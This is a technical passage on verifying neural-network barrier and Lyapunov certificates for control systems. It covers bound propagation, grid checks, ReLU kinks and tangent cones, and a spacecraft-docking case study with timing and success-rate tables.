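
Consider B = x² − 0.64 on the interval from 0.4 to 1.2. The crudest way to bound the policy is to propagate intervals through the network. ReLU(2x + 1) lies between 1.8 and 3.4 and ReLU(2x − 1) between 0 and 1.4, which gives bounds on u of −2.4 and 0.6. The true range is −1 to −0.8. The interval bounds are loose because they treat the two neurons' inputs as independent, when both depend on the same x.

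Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Throughout the interval 2x + 1 is positive, so u = −2x + ReLU(2x − 1) exactly. The input z = 2x − 1 runs from −0.2 to 1.4. Over that range ReLU(z) lies above the line z and below the chord 0.875(z + 0.2), and substituting these two lines gives

−1 ≤ u ≤ −0.25x − 0.7.

The right-hand side is at most −0.8, so this calculation recovers the true range. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives the remaining bounds. The velocity x + u lies between −0.6 and 0.4, and 2x lies between 0.8 and 2.4, so their product, the Lie derivative, lies between −1.44 and 0.96. B lies between −0.48 and 0.80. These bounds allow B to be zero at a point where the Lie derivative is positive, so the check is inconclusive and the verifier cuts the interval in half.

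| Interval | Bounds on B | Bounds on LB | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 1.2] | −0.48 to 0.80 | −1.44 to 0.96 | split |
| [0.4, 0.8] | −0.48 to 0 | −0.96 to 0 | split |
| [0.8, 1.2] | 0 to 0.80 | −0.48 to 0.48 | split |
| [0.4, 0.6] | −0.48 to −0.28 | not needed | discarded |
| [0.6, 0.8] | −0.28 to 0 | −0.64 to −0.24 | proved |
| [0.8, 1.0] | 0 to 0.36 | −0.40 to 0 | split |
| [1.0, 1.2] | 0.36 to 0.80 | not needed | discarded |
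| [0.8, 0.9] | 0 to 0.17 | −0.36 to −0.16 | proved |
| [0.9, 1.0] | 0.17 to 0.36 | not needed | discarded |

The verifier discards three pieces because B has no zero in them. The Lie derivative is negative throughout [0.6, 0.8] and [0.8, 0.9], which is more than the condition requires. The negative side is a mirror image, and B has no zero between −0.4 and 0.4 or beyond ±1.2, so these nine intervals complete the proof.

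The same procedure can refute a candidate. For B = x² − 1.21, the Lie derivative is between 0 and 0.48 on the piece [1.0, 1.2]. B is −0.21 at one end and 0.23 at the other, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The condition fails at that point, and the verifier doesn't need to locate it.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes verifiers that split on a neuron instead of the set of states, treating the neuron as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. On [0.4, 1.2], treating ReLU(2x − 1) as active gives u = −1 exactly. But basic bound propagation handles each neuron separately and would not use the fact that this neuron is active only when x ≥ 0.5. β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, uses adjustable multipliers to include such constraints in the bounds.

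If B is itself a network, the verifier also needs bounds on its gradient. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, worked these out for smooth networks. By the chain rule the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, so the difficulty lies in bounding products of uncertain quantities. Their solution is an inequality from the 1970s due to McCormick. If a ≥ a₁ and b ≥ b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0, and expanding the brackets gives

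ab ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The method applies the inequality layer by layer, and then to the product of the gradient and the velocity. It checks the resulting bounds on simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition on a simplex, the method cuts that simplex along its longest edge.

The method of Vertovec and colleagues checked two tanh candidates, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on a modest graphics card, while dReal needed 635 and 1,820 seconds for the same networks. A candidate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. But another candidate with two layers of 64 took 2,147 seconds and about three million simplices, so network size is again a poor predictor of the effort. The tests used control barrier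 functions, but the method should also work for a fixed neural policy, since the same technique bounds the policy's output.

Most of the splitting in their experiments happened where B or the left-hand side of the condition was close to zero. The toy system shows why. The valid certificate B = x² − 0.99 is zero at about 0.995, and the velocity changes sign at 1. A piece that contains 0.995 must end before 1 to yield a proof, so the pieces there must be roughly a hundred times shorter than the original interval. As c approaches 1, the number of splits grows without limit. Tools described as "complete" are therefore complete only under a condition. Marzari and colleagues add, in their comparison of tools, that some are complete only if their bounds are combined with exhaustive splitting or an exact linear programming solver.

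### Checking a grid of points

Checking a finite set of test points can also prove that a function g is negative at every state if, as with the training margin earlier, we know a limit on how fast g can change between them. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that g(x) and g(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y. If every state lies within a distance η of some test point, and g is below −Lη at all the test points, then g is negative everywhere.

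The Lie derivative condition applies only where B = 0, and grid points rarely satisfy that equation, so the verifier tests every grid point with |B| ≤ Lη, where L is a Lipschitz constant for B. At each of these points, it requires the Lie derivative of B to be below −Mη, where M is a Lipschitz constant for the Lie derivative. If B(x) = 0 at some state x, then |B| is at most Lη at the nearest grid point, so the verifier has tested that point, and the Lie derivative at x is below −Mη + Mη = 0.

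For the toy system with |x| ≤ 1.2, the constants are L = 2.4 and M = 2.8. The grid consists of the multiples of 0.2, so η = 0.1, and its thirteen points are the ones used earlier as training samples. For B = x² − 0.64, only ±0.8 satisfy |B| ≤ Lη = 0.24. The Lie derivative at both points is −0.32, which is below −Mη = −0.28, so the thirteen evaluations prove the condition.

For the invalid candidate x² − 1.21, the points ±1.0 and ±1.2 now fall within the band, and their Lie derivatives, 0 and 0.48, fail the test. The training loss did not penalize this violation because its band had a fixed width and no sample fell inside it. Tying the width of the band to the grid spacing prevents this. A failed grid check still doesn't prove that a candidate is invalid, though. B isn't zero at any of these four points, so the failure may only mean that the grid is too coarse.

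The weak point is the constant M, which must be a proven upper limit. The steepest slope found among the samples is not enough, because the slope may be steeper between them. Adding up weights gives a safe limit but usually a loose one. For the toy policy, it gives a slope of 4 when the steepest true slope is 2, and using 4 in the formula for the Lie derivative raises M from 2.8 to 16.4. The grid must then be about six times finer in each dimension, which with six state variables would mean roughly 40,000 times as many points. Splitting works better because it computes new bounds for each piece and refines only where the bounds are inconclusive.

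### Certificates with corners

A ReLU certificate has no Lie derivative at its kinks, because its slope jumps there. For example, the slope of |x| − 0.8 jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The jump is harmless in this one-variable example, because the kink is not on the zero-level set, x = ±0.8. With two or more variables, the kinks lie along lines or surfaces, and the zero-level set usually crosses them and has corners where it does.

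One might hope to ignore the corners, since they make up a vanishing fraction of the boundary. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this leads to a wrong answer. Let

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where the action u can be any number. In the sign convention used here, their candidate is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, and its zero-level set is a diamond. On every straight edge of the diamond, some action makes B decrease. At the top corner, (0, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) on the right and (−1, 1) on the left, so B changes at a rate of u + 5 on one side and −u + 5 on the other. Preventing an increase on both sides would require u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5 at once. In fact x₂ rises at a rate of 5 at the corner whatever the action is, and the state leaves through the top.

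A correct test at a corner requires a substitute for the gradient. The tangent cone of a region at a boundary point is, informally, the set of velocities that point into the region or run along its edge. By Nagumo's theorem, a region, with or without corners, is invariant exactly when the velocity lies in the tangent cone at every boundary point. The gradient version given earlier is the special case for smooth B. Wang and colleagues note that the cone is hard to compute for general sets.

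Zhang and colleagues worked out the cone for ReLU networks. A velocity lies in the cone if it carries the state into at least one of the linear regions touching the point, or along that region's edge, without increasing B there. At the top of the diamond, entering the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, but preventing an increase in B there requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand region leads to a similar contradiction, so the test correctly rejects the candidate.

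Zhang and colleagues' verifier checks whether some permitted action passes the test at each boundary point. This is the right check for a safety filter, but it is weaker than checking whether a given policy is safe. For a drone avoiding an obstacle, their method accepted a candidate that dReal had rejected in combination with a particular controller. At dReal's counterexample, B was −0.0033, almost on the boundary, and that controller made B rise at a rate of 1.30. They count the rejection as a false negative of the older approach, but it is useful to someone who intends to use the controller unaltered.

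The cone test also requires a lot of enumeration, because the verifier must examine the regions' interiors and every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. *SEEV*, a 2024 follow-up, therefore distinguishes "hyperplane" counterexamples, which lie inside a linear region, from "hinge" counterexamples, which lie at a kink between regions.

### One test per region

Ren and colleagues showed that for a fixed closed loop the combinations are unnecessary. In the present sign convention, their theorem states that the region B ≤ 0 is invariant if and only if

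w·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state x of the linear region where B(x) = 0,

for each linear region that properly meets the boundary, where w is the gradient of B in that region and f is the closed-loop velocity. "Properly" means that the zero-level set cuts through the region or coincides with one of its faces. A region that the boundary touches only at a corner doesn't count.

The theorem relies on the Clarke tangent cone instead. At a corner, the cone of Zhang and colleagues contains any velocity that suits at least one of the adjoining regions, while a velocity in Clarke's cone must suit all those that properly meet the boundary. This stricter requirement does not rule out any valid certificates.

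Consider B = min(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can also compute. The region B ≤ 0 consists of three quadrants of the plane, with an inward-pointing corner at the origin. Let the velocity be (1, −1) everywhere. At the origin, the more lenient cone contains this velocity because it points into the lower right quadrant, which is part of the region. Clarke's cone does not contain it, because x₁ increases and B = x₁ on one side of the kink. The region is not invariant, because a state that starts on the boundary at (0, 0.1) moves immediately to where both coordinates are positive. Both tests detect the violation at (0, 0.1), and Clarke's also detects one at the corner. When applied to the whole boundary, the two tests give the same overall result, because the velocity is continuous and a violation at a corner implies violations beside it.

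A controller that can switch abruptly at the diamond's corner may satisfy the requirement on both adjoining edges. A fixed continuous policy takes nearly the same action on both edges close to the corner, so it must violate the requirement on at least one of them. Testing each region separately will find the violation.

When n regions meet at a boundary point, checking each region separately takes at most n tests, while checking every combination takes 2ⁿ − 1. For eight regions, that is at most eight tests instead of 255. The theorem uses "≤" where the condition for smooth certificates has "<". This does not allow counterexamples like x³, because Ren and colleagues assume that B is positive immediately outside the region and negative throughout its interior, which rules out a linear region where B is zero everywhere.

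Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a violation disproves invariance. The earlier method can't be used to disprove invariance, because numerical optimisers do not accept strict inequalities such as "strictly inside this region", and an implementation has to replace them with non-strict ones. According to Ren and colleagues, the resulting condition is stronger than invariance, so a candidate that fails it may still be valid.

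Some other verifiers assign the ReLU function a derivative at its kink and use that value to bound the Lie derivative. Ren and colleagues object that this lacks a rigorous basis, but their own theorem seems to provide one in many cases. If the bounds cover the gradient of every region that meets the boundary, and the closed loop is continuous, a successful check implies the condition above.

### Tracing the boundary

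To find the relevant regions, the software of Ren and colleagues picks one initial and one unsafe state at which B has opposite signs. It repeatedly halves the segment between them, keeping the half on which B changes sign, until the segment is very short. It then uses bounds on the neurons to identify a linear region that contains a piece of the zero-level set of B. A linear program determines which faces of this region the zero-level set crosses. The software moves to the neighbouring regions across those faces and repeats the process until it finds no new ones. This reaches every relevant region if the zero-level set is connected. If the set has several separate parts, it is enough to trace the one that encloses the initial states and keeps out the unsafe ones.

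Tracing the boundary also simplifies the conditions on initial and unsafe states. If the initial set is connected, doesn't touch the boundary and has one state inside the region, the whole set is inside. A similar argument applies to the unsafe set. The software therefore never needs to examine the linear regions away from the boundary.

In each region, a local optimiser first looks for a state where w·f(x) is positive. Any such state refutes the candidate, even if w·f(x) is larger elsewhere. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. If dReal returns δ-satisfiable, such a state may or may not exist. When the equations of motion are linear, the problem is a linear program, and its optimum shows whether such a state exists without using dReal.

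Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidates on four systems with between two and six state variables. The initial states formed a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, and the unsafe states formed a ball of radius 1 around the point whose coordinates are all 3. None of the systems has a neural controller, and all four are easy control problems. In three of them every state decays to zero, and in the fourth, Arch3, every state other than the origin approaches a circle of radius 1. The experiments therefore measure how hard the certificates are to check, not how well the method works on a complicated closed loop. Ren and colleagues used the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues as the baseline. The table gives ten of the 24 results. The published times have no unit but are presumably in seconds.

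| System (state variables) | Neurons per hidden layer | Linear regions on the boundary | Time, Ren and colleagues | Result | Time, Zhang and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 (2) | 32 | 48 | 3.9 | proved | 24.1 | proved |
| Arch3 (2) | 128 | 188 | 204.8 | refuted | 198.2 | unknown |
| Arch3 (2) | 64, 64 | 206 | 216.0 | proved | 283.0 | proved |
| Complex (3) | 96 | 2,584 | 469.5 | proved | 1,377.0 | unknown |
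| Complex (3) | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 19,686.5 | proved | out of memory | – |
| Linear4d (4) | 32 | 1,204 | 88.1 | proved | 1,110.5 | unknown |
| Linear4d (4) | 24, 24 | 11,522 | 22,571.4 | refuted | out of memory | – |
| Decay (6) | 8, 8 | 687 | 347.7 | proved | 4,381.3 | unknown |
| Decay (6) | 20 | 7,087 | 19,842.2 | proved | out of memory | – |
| Decay (6) | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 31,112.6 | refuted | out of memory | – |

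The new method settled all 24 cases, with 17 proofs and 7 refutations. The baseline proved the five valid candidates for Arch3 and none for the other systems. It returned "unknown" thirteen times and ran out of memory six times. Its five proofs hold only if the optimiser found the true optimum in every region. Ren and colleagues describe their method as consistently faster. The exception is the Arch3 candidate with 128 neurons, where the baseline was slightly faster but reached no conclusion.

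A learner had fitted all the candidates to data, but more than a quarter were invalid. The seven refutations matter for training because an answer of "unknown" would have left the user unsure whether to retrain the candidate or give the verifier more time.

Listing the regions took most of the running time in nearly every case. For the Decay candidate with two layers of 12 neurons, it took 31,100 time units, and the search that refuted the candidate took 13. The Decay candidate with two layers of 8 neurons was an exception. Listing its 687 regions took 46 units, while dReal needed 183 to prove the Lie derivative condition on them. A neural policy in the loop would increase dReal's running time, because f would include the policy's formula, which dReal would have to handle in every region.

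## What verification costs, measured on a spacecraft controller

Ren and colleagues timed individual checks, each of a single candidate certificate. Obtaining a certificate usually takes several rounds of training and checking, and some attempts fail. The total time depends on the number of state variables, the size of the networks, the number of rounds and the share of attempts that fail.

### Four sources of cost

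A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points for a system with two state variables and 10¹² for one with six. At a million evaluations per second, the smaller grid takes a hundredth of a second and the larger one nearly twelve days. Splitting avoids much of this work, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Network size matters because of the exponential worst case mentioned earlier. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a counterexample can be checked quickly. A query with 160 neurons has up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers work in practice because they can usually discard almost all of these combinations in large groups.

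Each additional round adds another bout of training and another check, and the learner discards every candidate except the last. (The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues has no such rounds.)

Failed runs are easy to overlook because an average over successful runs leaves them out. Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, and one abandons it after T hours and starts again. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so the expected total time is

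m + T(1 − p)/p,

where m is the average length of a successful run. With p = 0.2 and T = 12, the failures alone take 48 hours.

### The docking task

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports the times, rounds and failures for one control problem in enough detail to separate these costs. In this problem, from a 2022 set of aerospace benchmarks, a small spacecraft called the deputy must dock with another called the chief.

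The deputy has a mass m of 12 kg and thrusters that can push with up to 1 newton along each of two axes. Its state has four variables: its position (x, y) relative to the chief, in metres, and its velocity along each axis. The motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two spacecraft in neighbouring orbits:

d²x/dt² = 2n dy/dt + 3n²x + Fₓ/m,

d²y/dt² = −2n dx/dt + F_y/m.

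Here n is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second. At ten metres from the chief, the term 3n²x is about 0.00003 m/s², while a thruster can supply 0.083 m/s². Over short distances, the deputy therefore moves almost as it would in empty space.

The difficulty lies in a speed limit that depends on the distance to the chief:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance.

The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the chief and about 0.22 m/s ten metres away. One thruster at full power brings the deputy from rest to 0.2 m/s in 2.4 seconds, so a controller that pushes hard towards the chief breaks the limit within seconds.

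Mandal and colleagues used Marabou, a sound and complete verifier for piecewise linear networks. Marabou suits this task because the equations have an exact solution when thrust is constant over a time step, so with a ReLU controller the next state F(x) is a piecewise linear function of the current state. But the speed limit contains two square roots, one for the speed and one for the distance.

They replaced each root with linear upper and lower bounds. The largest component of the velocity vector along eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart is between 0.924 and 1 times the true speed, so dividing it by 0.924 gives an upper bound. The verifier treats a state as unsafe if the upper bound on its speed reaches the limit computed from the lower bound on its distance. This covers every state that is too fast, along with some that are not. With eight directions, it could forbid speeds as low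 as 0.185 m/s close to the chief. More directions would tighten the approximation but make the query longer.

The original docking region is a circle one metre across. For verification, Mandal and colleagues used a square with sides of 0.7 m, which fits inside the circle and can be described with linear inequalities alone. The deputy starts at rest with both coordinates in [−a, a]. A state is unsafe if the deputy exceeds the speed limit or either coordinate exceeds a + 1 in absolute value.

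### How safety varied in simulation

Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of several sizes without verification, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They simulated each controller 4,000 times, starting each run from a random position in [−10, 10] and limiting it to 2,000 steps.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Runs that obeyed the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
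|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

All but the smallest controller learned to dock, but safety showed no clear pattern with size. The controller with two layers of 32 neurons broke the speed limit in 95% of its runs, the one with two layers of 64 never did, and the one with two layers of 200 did in 8%. The table gives only one result per size, so luck in training may explain much of the variation. The smallest controller was presumably safe because it hardly moved. Even 4,000 runs without a violation don't prove that a controller is safe, for the reasons given earlier.

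For the verified experiments, Mandal and colleagues chose a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and a certificate with two hidden layers of 30 neurons each, roughly the smallest networks for which training and checking finished in a reasonable time.

They also made the task easier to verify. The original benchmark used tanh layers of 256 neurons and starting distances of up to 150 m. They switched to ReLU and began training from 5 m. They removed two inputs, the current speed and the current speed limit, because neither is a linear function of the state. They also changed the reward to measure distance as |x| + |y|, partly to discourage spiral paths towards the chief. The results therefore concern a controller designed for verification and much smaller than the one the benchmark's designers trained.

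### One step instead of fifty

The most direct way to prove that the deputy docks safely is to unroll the closed loop. The verifier makes one copy of the controller for each time step, connects the copies through the equations of motion and checks the whole chain. The controller has 40 ReLUs, and docking took at least 50 steps on average for every size in the table, so the unrolled query has about 2,000 ReLUs, and more for slower trajectories.

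A certificate query covers one step and contains 160 ReLUs: 60 for the certificate at the present state, 40 for the controller and 60 for the certificate at the next state. Both counts leave out the few extra neurons that clip the thrust. The smaller query also proves a stronger result, because it holds for trajectories of any length.

Mandal and colleagues also tried to verify the controller without a learned certificate. In one attempt, they tried to prove that some simple quantity, such as the distance to the chief, always improves within a few steps. The verifier kept finding counterexamples in cone-shaped regions near the axes, where the deputy has to make elaborate manoeuvres. In another, they divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could move to the second. If no path of arrows formed a loop or left the permitted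 region, every trajectory would have to dock. But loops appeared even when the deputy did dock and the cells were small, because the controller's behaviour is hard to predict at speeds close to zero.

### A certificate for reaching and avoiding

A barrier certificate would prove that the deputy never breaks the speed limit, but a deputy that never moves satisfies that too. The task is to reach the docking region while avoiding the unsafe states, which Mandal and colleagues call reach-while-avoid. In the present sign convention, their certificate has to satisfy

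- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) ≥ μ for every unsafe state x;
- B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal with B(x) ≤ 0.

The constants μ and ε are positive. The first two conditions are essentially those of an ordinary barrier certificate. The third requires B to fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the goal. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore never enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal. If B has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling, so the trajectory must reach the goal.

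For the toy system with steps of 0.1, let the certificate be B = x² − 0.64 and the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1. Outside the goal, wherever B ≤ 0, B falls by at least 0.0019 per step. B starts at −0.39 or lower and can never go below −0.64, so the system reaches the goal within 132 steps, though it actually needs at most 16. The biased controller described earlier has no certificate of this kind because it settles at x = 0.3, where the next state is again 0.3 and no function of the state can decrease.

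The time bound for the spacecraft is much weaker. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so if the lowest value of B were −1, the bound would be ten million steps. The proof guarantees that the deputy eventually docks, but gives no useful deadline. The guarantee also ends when the deputy enters the docking region, since the third condition doesn't apply there.

### Fixing the certificate where the answer is known

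A network must learn all three conditions at once, which Mandal and colleagues found very hard even for small starting regions. Their first remedy, filtering, uses the fact that the goal and the unsafe set are already known. A short piece of code returns −11 if the state lies in the goal and 0.2 if it is unsafe. The network computes B only for the remaining states.

The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so it needs no training or checking. Filtering also makes the condition on decrease easier to learn. An untrained network may give some goal states high values, which would make a step into them count as a violation. Filtering fixes the value there at −11, so such a step always satisfies the condition. The filtered B jumps at the edges of the two sets, but the discrete-time proof doesn't require a continuous function.

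The verifier still has to check the initial states and every step from a state that lies outside the goal and unsafe sets and has B(x) ≤ 0. The next state must not be unsafe, and it must either lie in the goal or have a B value at least ε lower.

Training uses the loss described earlier, without its term for unsafe states. The decrease term has ten times the weight of the initial-state term because the decrease condition is much harder to satisfy. At sampled states, the loss requires a decrease of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times what the verifier requires. Marabou is the verifier in the counterexample-guided loop.

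Mandal and colleagues made five attempts for each starting region, with a limit of 12 hours each, on a cluster of eight-core machines. They compared filtered certificates with their own implementation of plain ones. The times and numbers of rounds are averages over successful runs.

| Starting region | Plain: successes | Plain: hours | Filtered: successes | Filtered: hours | Filtered: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
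| [−1, 1] | 1 of 5 | 3.0 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| [−2, 2] | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| [−3, 3] | 0 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| [−4, 4] | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| [−5, 5] | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | – | – |

Filtering clearly helps, but failed runs take up most of the time with both methods. The 13 successful runs took about 23 hours in total, while the 37 failed runs took 444. The average time for [−3, 3] is slightly lower than for [−2, 2] only because it leaves out the three runs out of five that failed. If the true success rate for [−3, 3] is two in five, which is a rough estimate from so few runs, the formula above gives an expected time of about 20 hours.

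Each round also took longer as the region grew, from about 15 minutes in a successful run for [−1, 1] to about 44 minutes in one for [−3, 3].

### Chaining certificates

The second remedy, composition, divides the journey into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. Suppose the first stage produces a controller that docks from anywhere in [−3, 3], with certificate B₀. The second controller starts from anywhere in [−5, 5] and only has to reach a state outside the first stage's unsafe set where B₀ ≤ 0, because the first controller can take over from there and dock. Each later controller likewise has to reach the region that the previous stage's certificate covers.

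The goal of the second stage is the region B₀ ≤ 0, which can include states where the deputy is moving, as it will be when it arrives. The first certificate proves that the first controller docks safely from every state in that region. The square [−3, 3] would not work as the goal because it represents only states at rest.

During flight, a switch selects the controller with the smallest starting region that contains the deputy. When the deputy reaches that stage's goal, the switch selects the next controller inwards. Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so the whole sequence does too.

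Composition makes each query somewhat larger, because the verifier must evaluate the previous certificate to tell whether a state is in the goal. This adds at most 120 ReLUs to the original 160, however long the chain is. Mandal and colleagues decided against counting the regions of all earlier certificates as part of the goal. Doing so would have left less for each new stage to cover, but each stage would have added another network to the query, which they judged would take too much computation.

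The longest chain had five stages and reached [−11, 11]. The table shows how long each stage took in its fastest and slowest successful runs.

| Stage | Successes | Fastest run, minutes | Slowest successful run, minutes | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 2 of 5 | 61 | 161 | 2.5 |
| [−5, 5] | 5 of 5 | 48 | 261 | 4.4 |
| [−7, 7] | 5 of 5 | 44 | 72 | 2.8 |
| [−9, 9] | 5 of 5 | 63 | 156 | 3.4 |
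| [−11, 11] | 5 of 5 | 129 | 332 | 2.6 |

Mandal and colleagues report a time of about 5.7 hours, which is the sum of the fastest runs at each stage. Achieving it would require running five attempts at each stage in parallel and moving on as soon as one succeeds, which uses about 29 machine-hours. Replacing only the last stage's fastest time with its average gives 7.7 hours. All 25 runs in the chain took about 85 machine-hours, including 36 on the three failures at the first stage.

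Composing certificates in stages is a large improvement over searching for a single one. No single certificate reached [−4, 4], while every run of every stage after the first succeeded. For [−3, 3], a single certificate is faster when the search works, taking 61 minutes in the best case against 142 for a chain that starts with [−2, 2]. But all the runs in that chain succeeded, and its two stages take about 3.4 hours on average, while repeated attempts at a single certificate are expected to take 20 hours.

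Adding stages can increase the total time. Reaching [−4, 4] took 1.8 hours on average with [−3, 3] as the only earlier stage, 3.1 hours with only [−2, 2], and 3.6 hours with both. These totals use the fastest run for every stage but the last, which favors chains that start with [−3, 3]. Mandal and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the intermediate regions and leave the question to future work.

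Chance also affects how long the process takes. In a separate test, Mandal and colleagues extended five certificates for [−2, 2] to [−4, 4], twice each. Starting from one of these certificates, the first attempt took three rounds and 1.6 hours, and the second took eight rounds and 5.8 hours. Starting from another, one attempt took four rounds and 1.7 hours, while the other took only three rounds but 2.8 hours.

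### What happened to the original controller

After each counterexample, the loop adjusts the weights of both the controller and the certificate, so the certificate applies to the controller the loop produces. The study does not verify a finished policy without retraining it. The proof for [−11, 11] covers five retrained controllers and the switch that selects between them.

Retraining was probably unavoidable. The simulation table omits controllers with layers of 20 neurons, but those with layers of 16 and 32 broke the speed limit in most runs. If the initial controller did the same from even one permitted starting state, no certificate for it could exist. Filtering and composition would also work with a fixed controller, which could fly every stage. However, the success rates come from a search that could change the controller whenever it prevented a proof, so they may be too optimistic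 for a fixed controller.

The verified region is also small. Its far corners are about 16 m from the chief, roughly a tenth of the starting distance in the original benchmark.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a later paper on docking, uses a quadratic certificate and generates proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The certificate's value falls by a constant factor at each step rather than a constant amount, so the bound on the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the starting value. This makes a definite docking time practical. The proofs also show that the spacecraft stays within the docking tolerance afterwards, which the certificates of Mandal and colleagues do not. But the model places no limit on thrust, so the result does not carry over to a deputy with one-newton thrusters.

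*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the 12 kg mass and the orbital rate, but combines a standard linear controller with a neural correction. It proves an upper bound of 1.23 on the closed loop's gain, which measures how strongly the system amplifies differences in its inputs. A simpler method gives a bound of 1.79. These bounds help in judging robustness, but they don't show that the deputy docks or obeys a speed limit. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) uses a neural network to approximate the set of states from which a spacecraft can dock safely.

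### The cost of more state variables

The docking study always has four state variables, so it cannot show how the computation needed for verification grows with their number. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) measures this for systems with two to eight state variables. It checks Lyapunov functions that were each trained together with a controller, without reinforcement learning. The results are still relevant because a Lyapunov function V minus a suitable constant is a barrier certificate, like the W − ℓ of Tuncali and colleagues. V must decrease throughout the region where that certificate is at most zero, except perhaps in a small ball well inside it, so the check is again harder than one confined to the boundary.

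Wei and colleagues use networks whose maximum slope is fixed in advance. They restrict the weights so that no hidden layer can increase the distance between two inputs, then scale the whole network by a chosen constant. The grid check described earlier has the weakness of needing a proven limit on the slope, which this design provides. The restriction also gives limits on the second and third derivatives, but it means the networks can represent fewer functions.

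The limit on the second derivative makes the bounds on each box much tighter. For a function g of one variable, on an interval with midpoint c and half-width r,

g(x) ≤ g(c) + |g′(c)| r + ½Hr²,

where H is an upper limit on the size of the second derivative. In the toy system, the Lie derivative of x² − 0.64 is 2x² − 2x for x between 0.5 and 1.2. Suppose the verifier wants to show that it is negative on [0.6, 0.9]. At the midpoint, 0.75, its value is −0.375. With only the overall slope limit of 2.8, the upper bound is −0.375 + 2.8 × 0.15 = 0.045, which is inconclusive. The slope at the midpoint is 1 and H is 4, so the new bound is −0.375 + 0.15 + 0.045 = −0.18, which settles the matter.

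The improvement grows with the number of state variables. If the verifier uses only a slope limit, the error on a box is proportional to the box's width, and getting the error below δ may take about (1/δ)ⁿ boxes for n state variables. With a limit on the second derivative, the error is proportional to the square of the width, and about (1/δ)ⁿᐟ² boxes are enough, which is still exponential in n but with half the exponent. Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits of this form. For δ = 0.001 and four variables, the second-derivative limit reduces the count from a trillion boxes to a million, ignoring constant factors.

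The check that V decreases, which was the slowest part of verification for most systems, was timed on an ordinary processor and on a graphics card. The times below are for a V with two layers.

| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues, processor | Wei and colleagues, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 989 s or over 1 h | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 3.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
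| Third-order system | 3 | 107 s or over 1 h | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | 89 s | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 h | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

The entries with "over" are runs that Wei and colleagues stopped before they finished. For the pendulum and the third-order system, dReal finished in only some trials. Wei and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN, a bound propagation tool related to the one described earlier. It took 4.4 seconds for the pendulum and failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems.

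The check took 78 times as much processor time for the drone as for the cart, which has two fewer state variables. It took 68 times as much time on the graphics card for the arm as for the drone. Each additional variable therefore multiplied the time by about eight or nine, although the systems also differ in other respects. For the cart, increasing the network depth from two layers to four raised the processor time from 89 seconds to almost half an hour. For the robot arm, halving the permitted slope of V cut the time on the graphics card from 9.5 hours to 5.1.

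The algorithm also stops and reports success when its upper and lower bounds agree to within the tolerance δ, even if the lower bound has not quite reached the required value. It has then proved the condition only to within δ. If the condition requires V to decrease at a rate greater than δ everywhere outside the small ball, V still decreases there despite this error.

### What monotone dynamics gain

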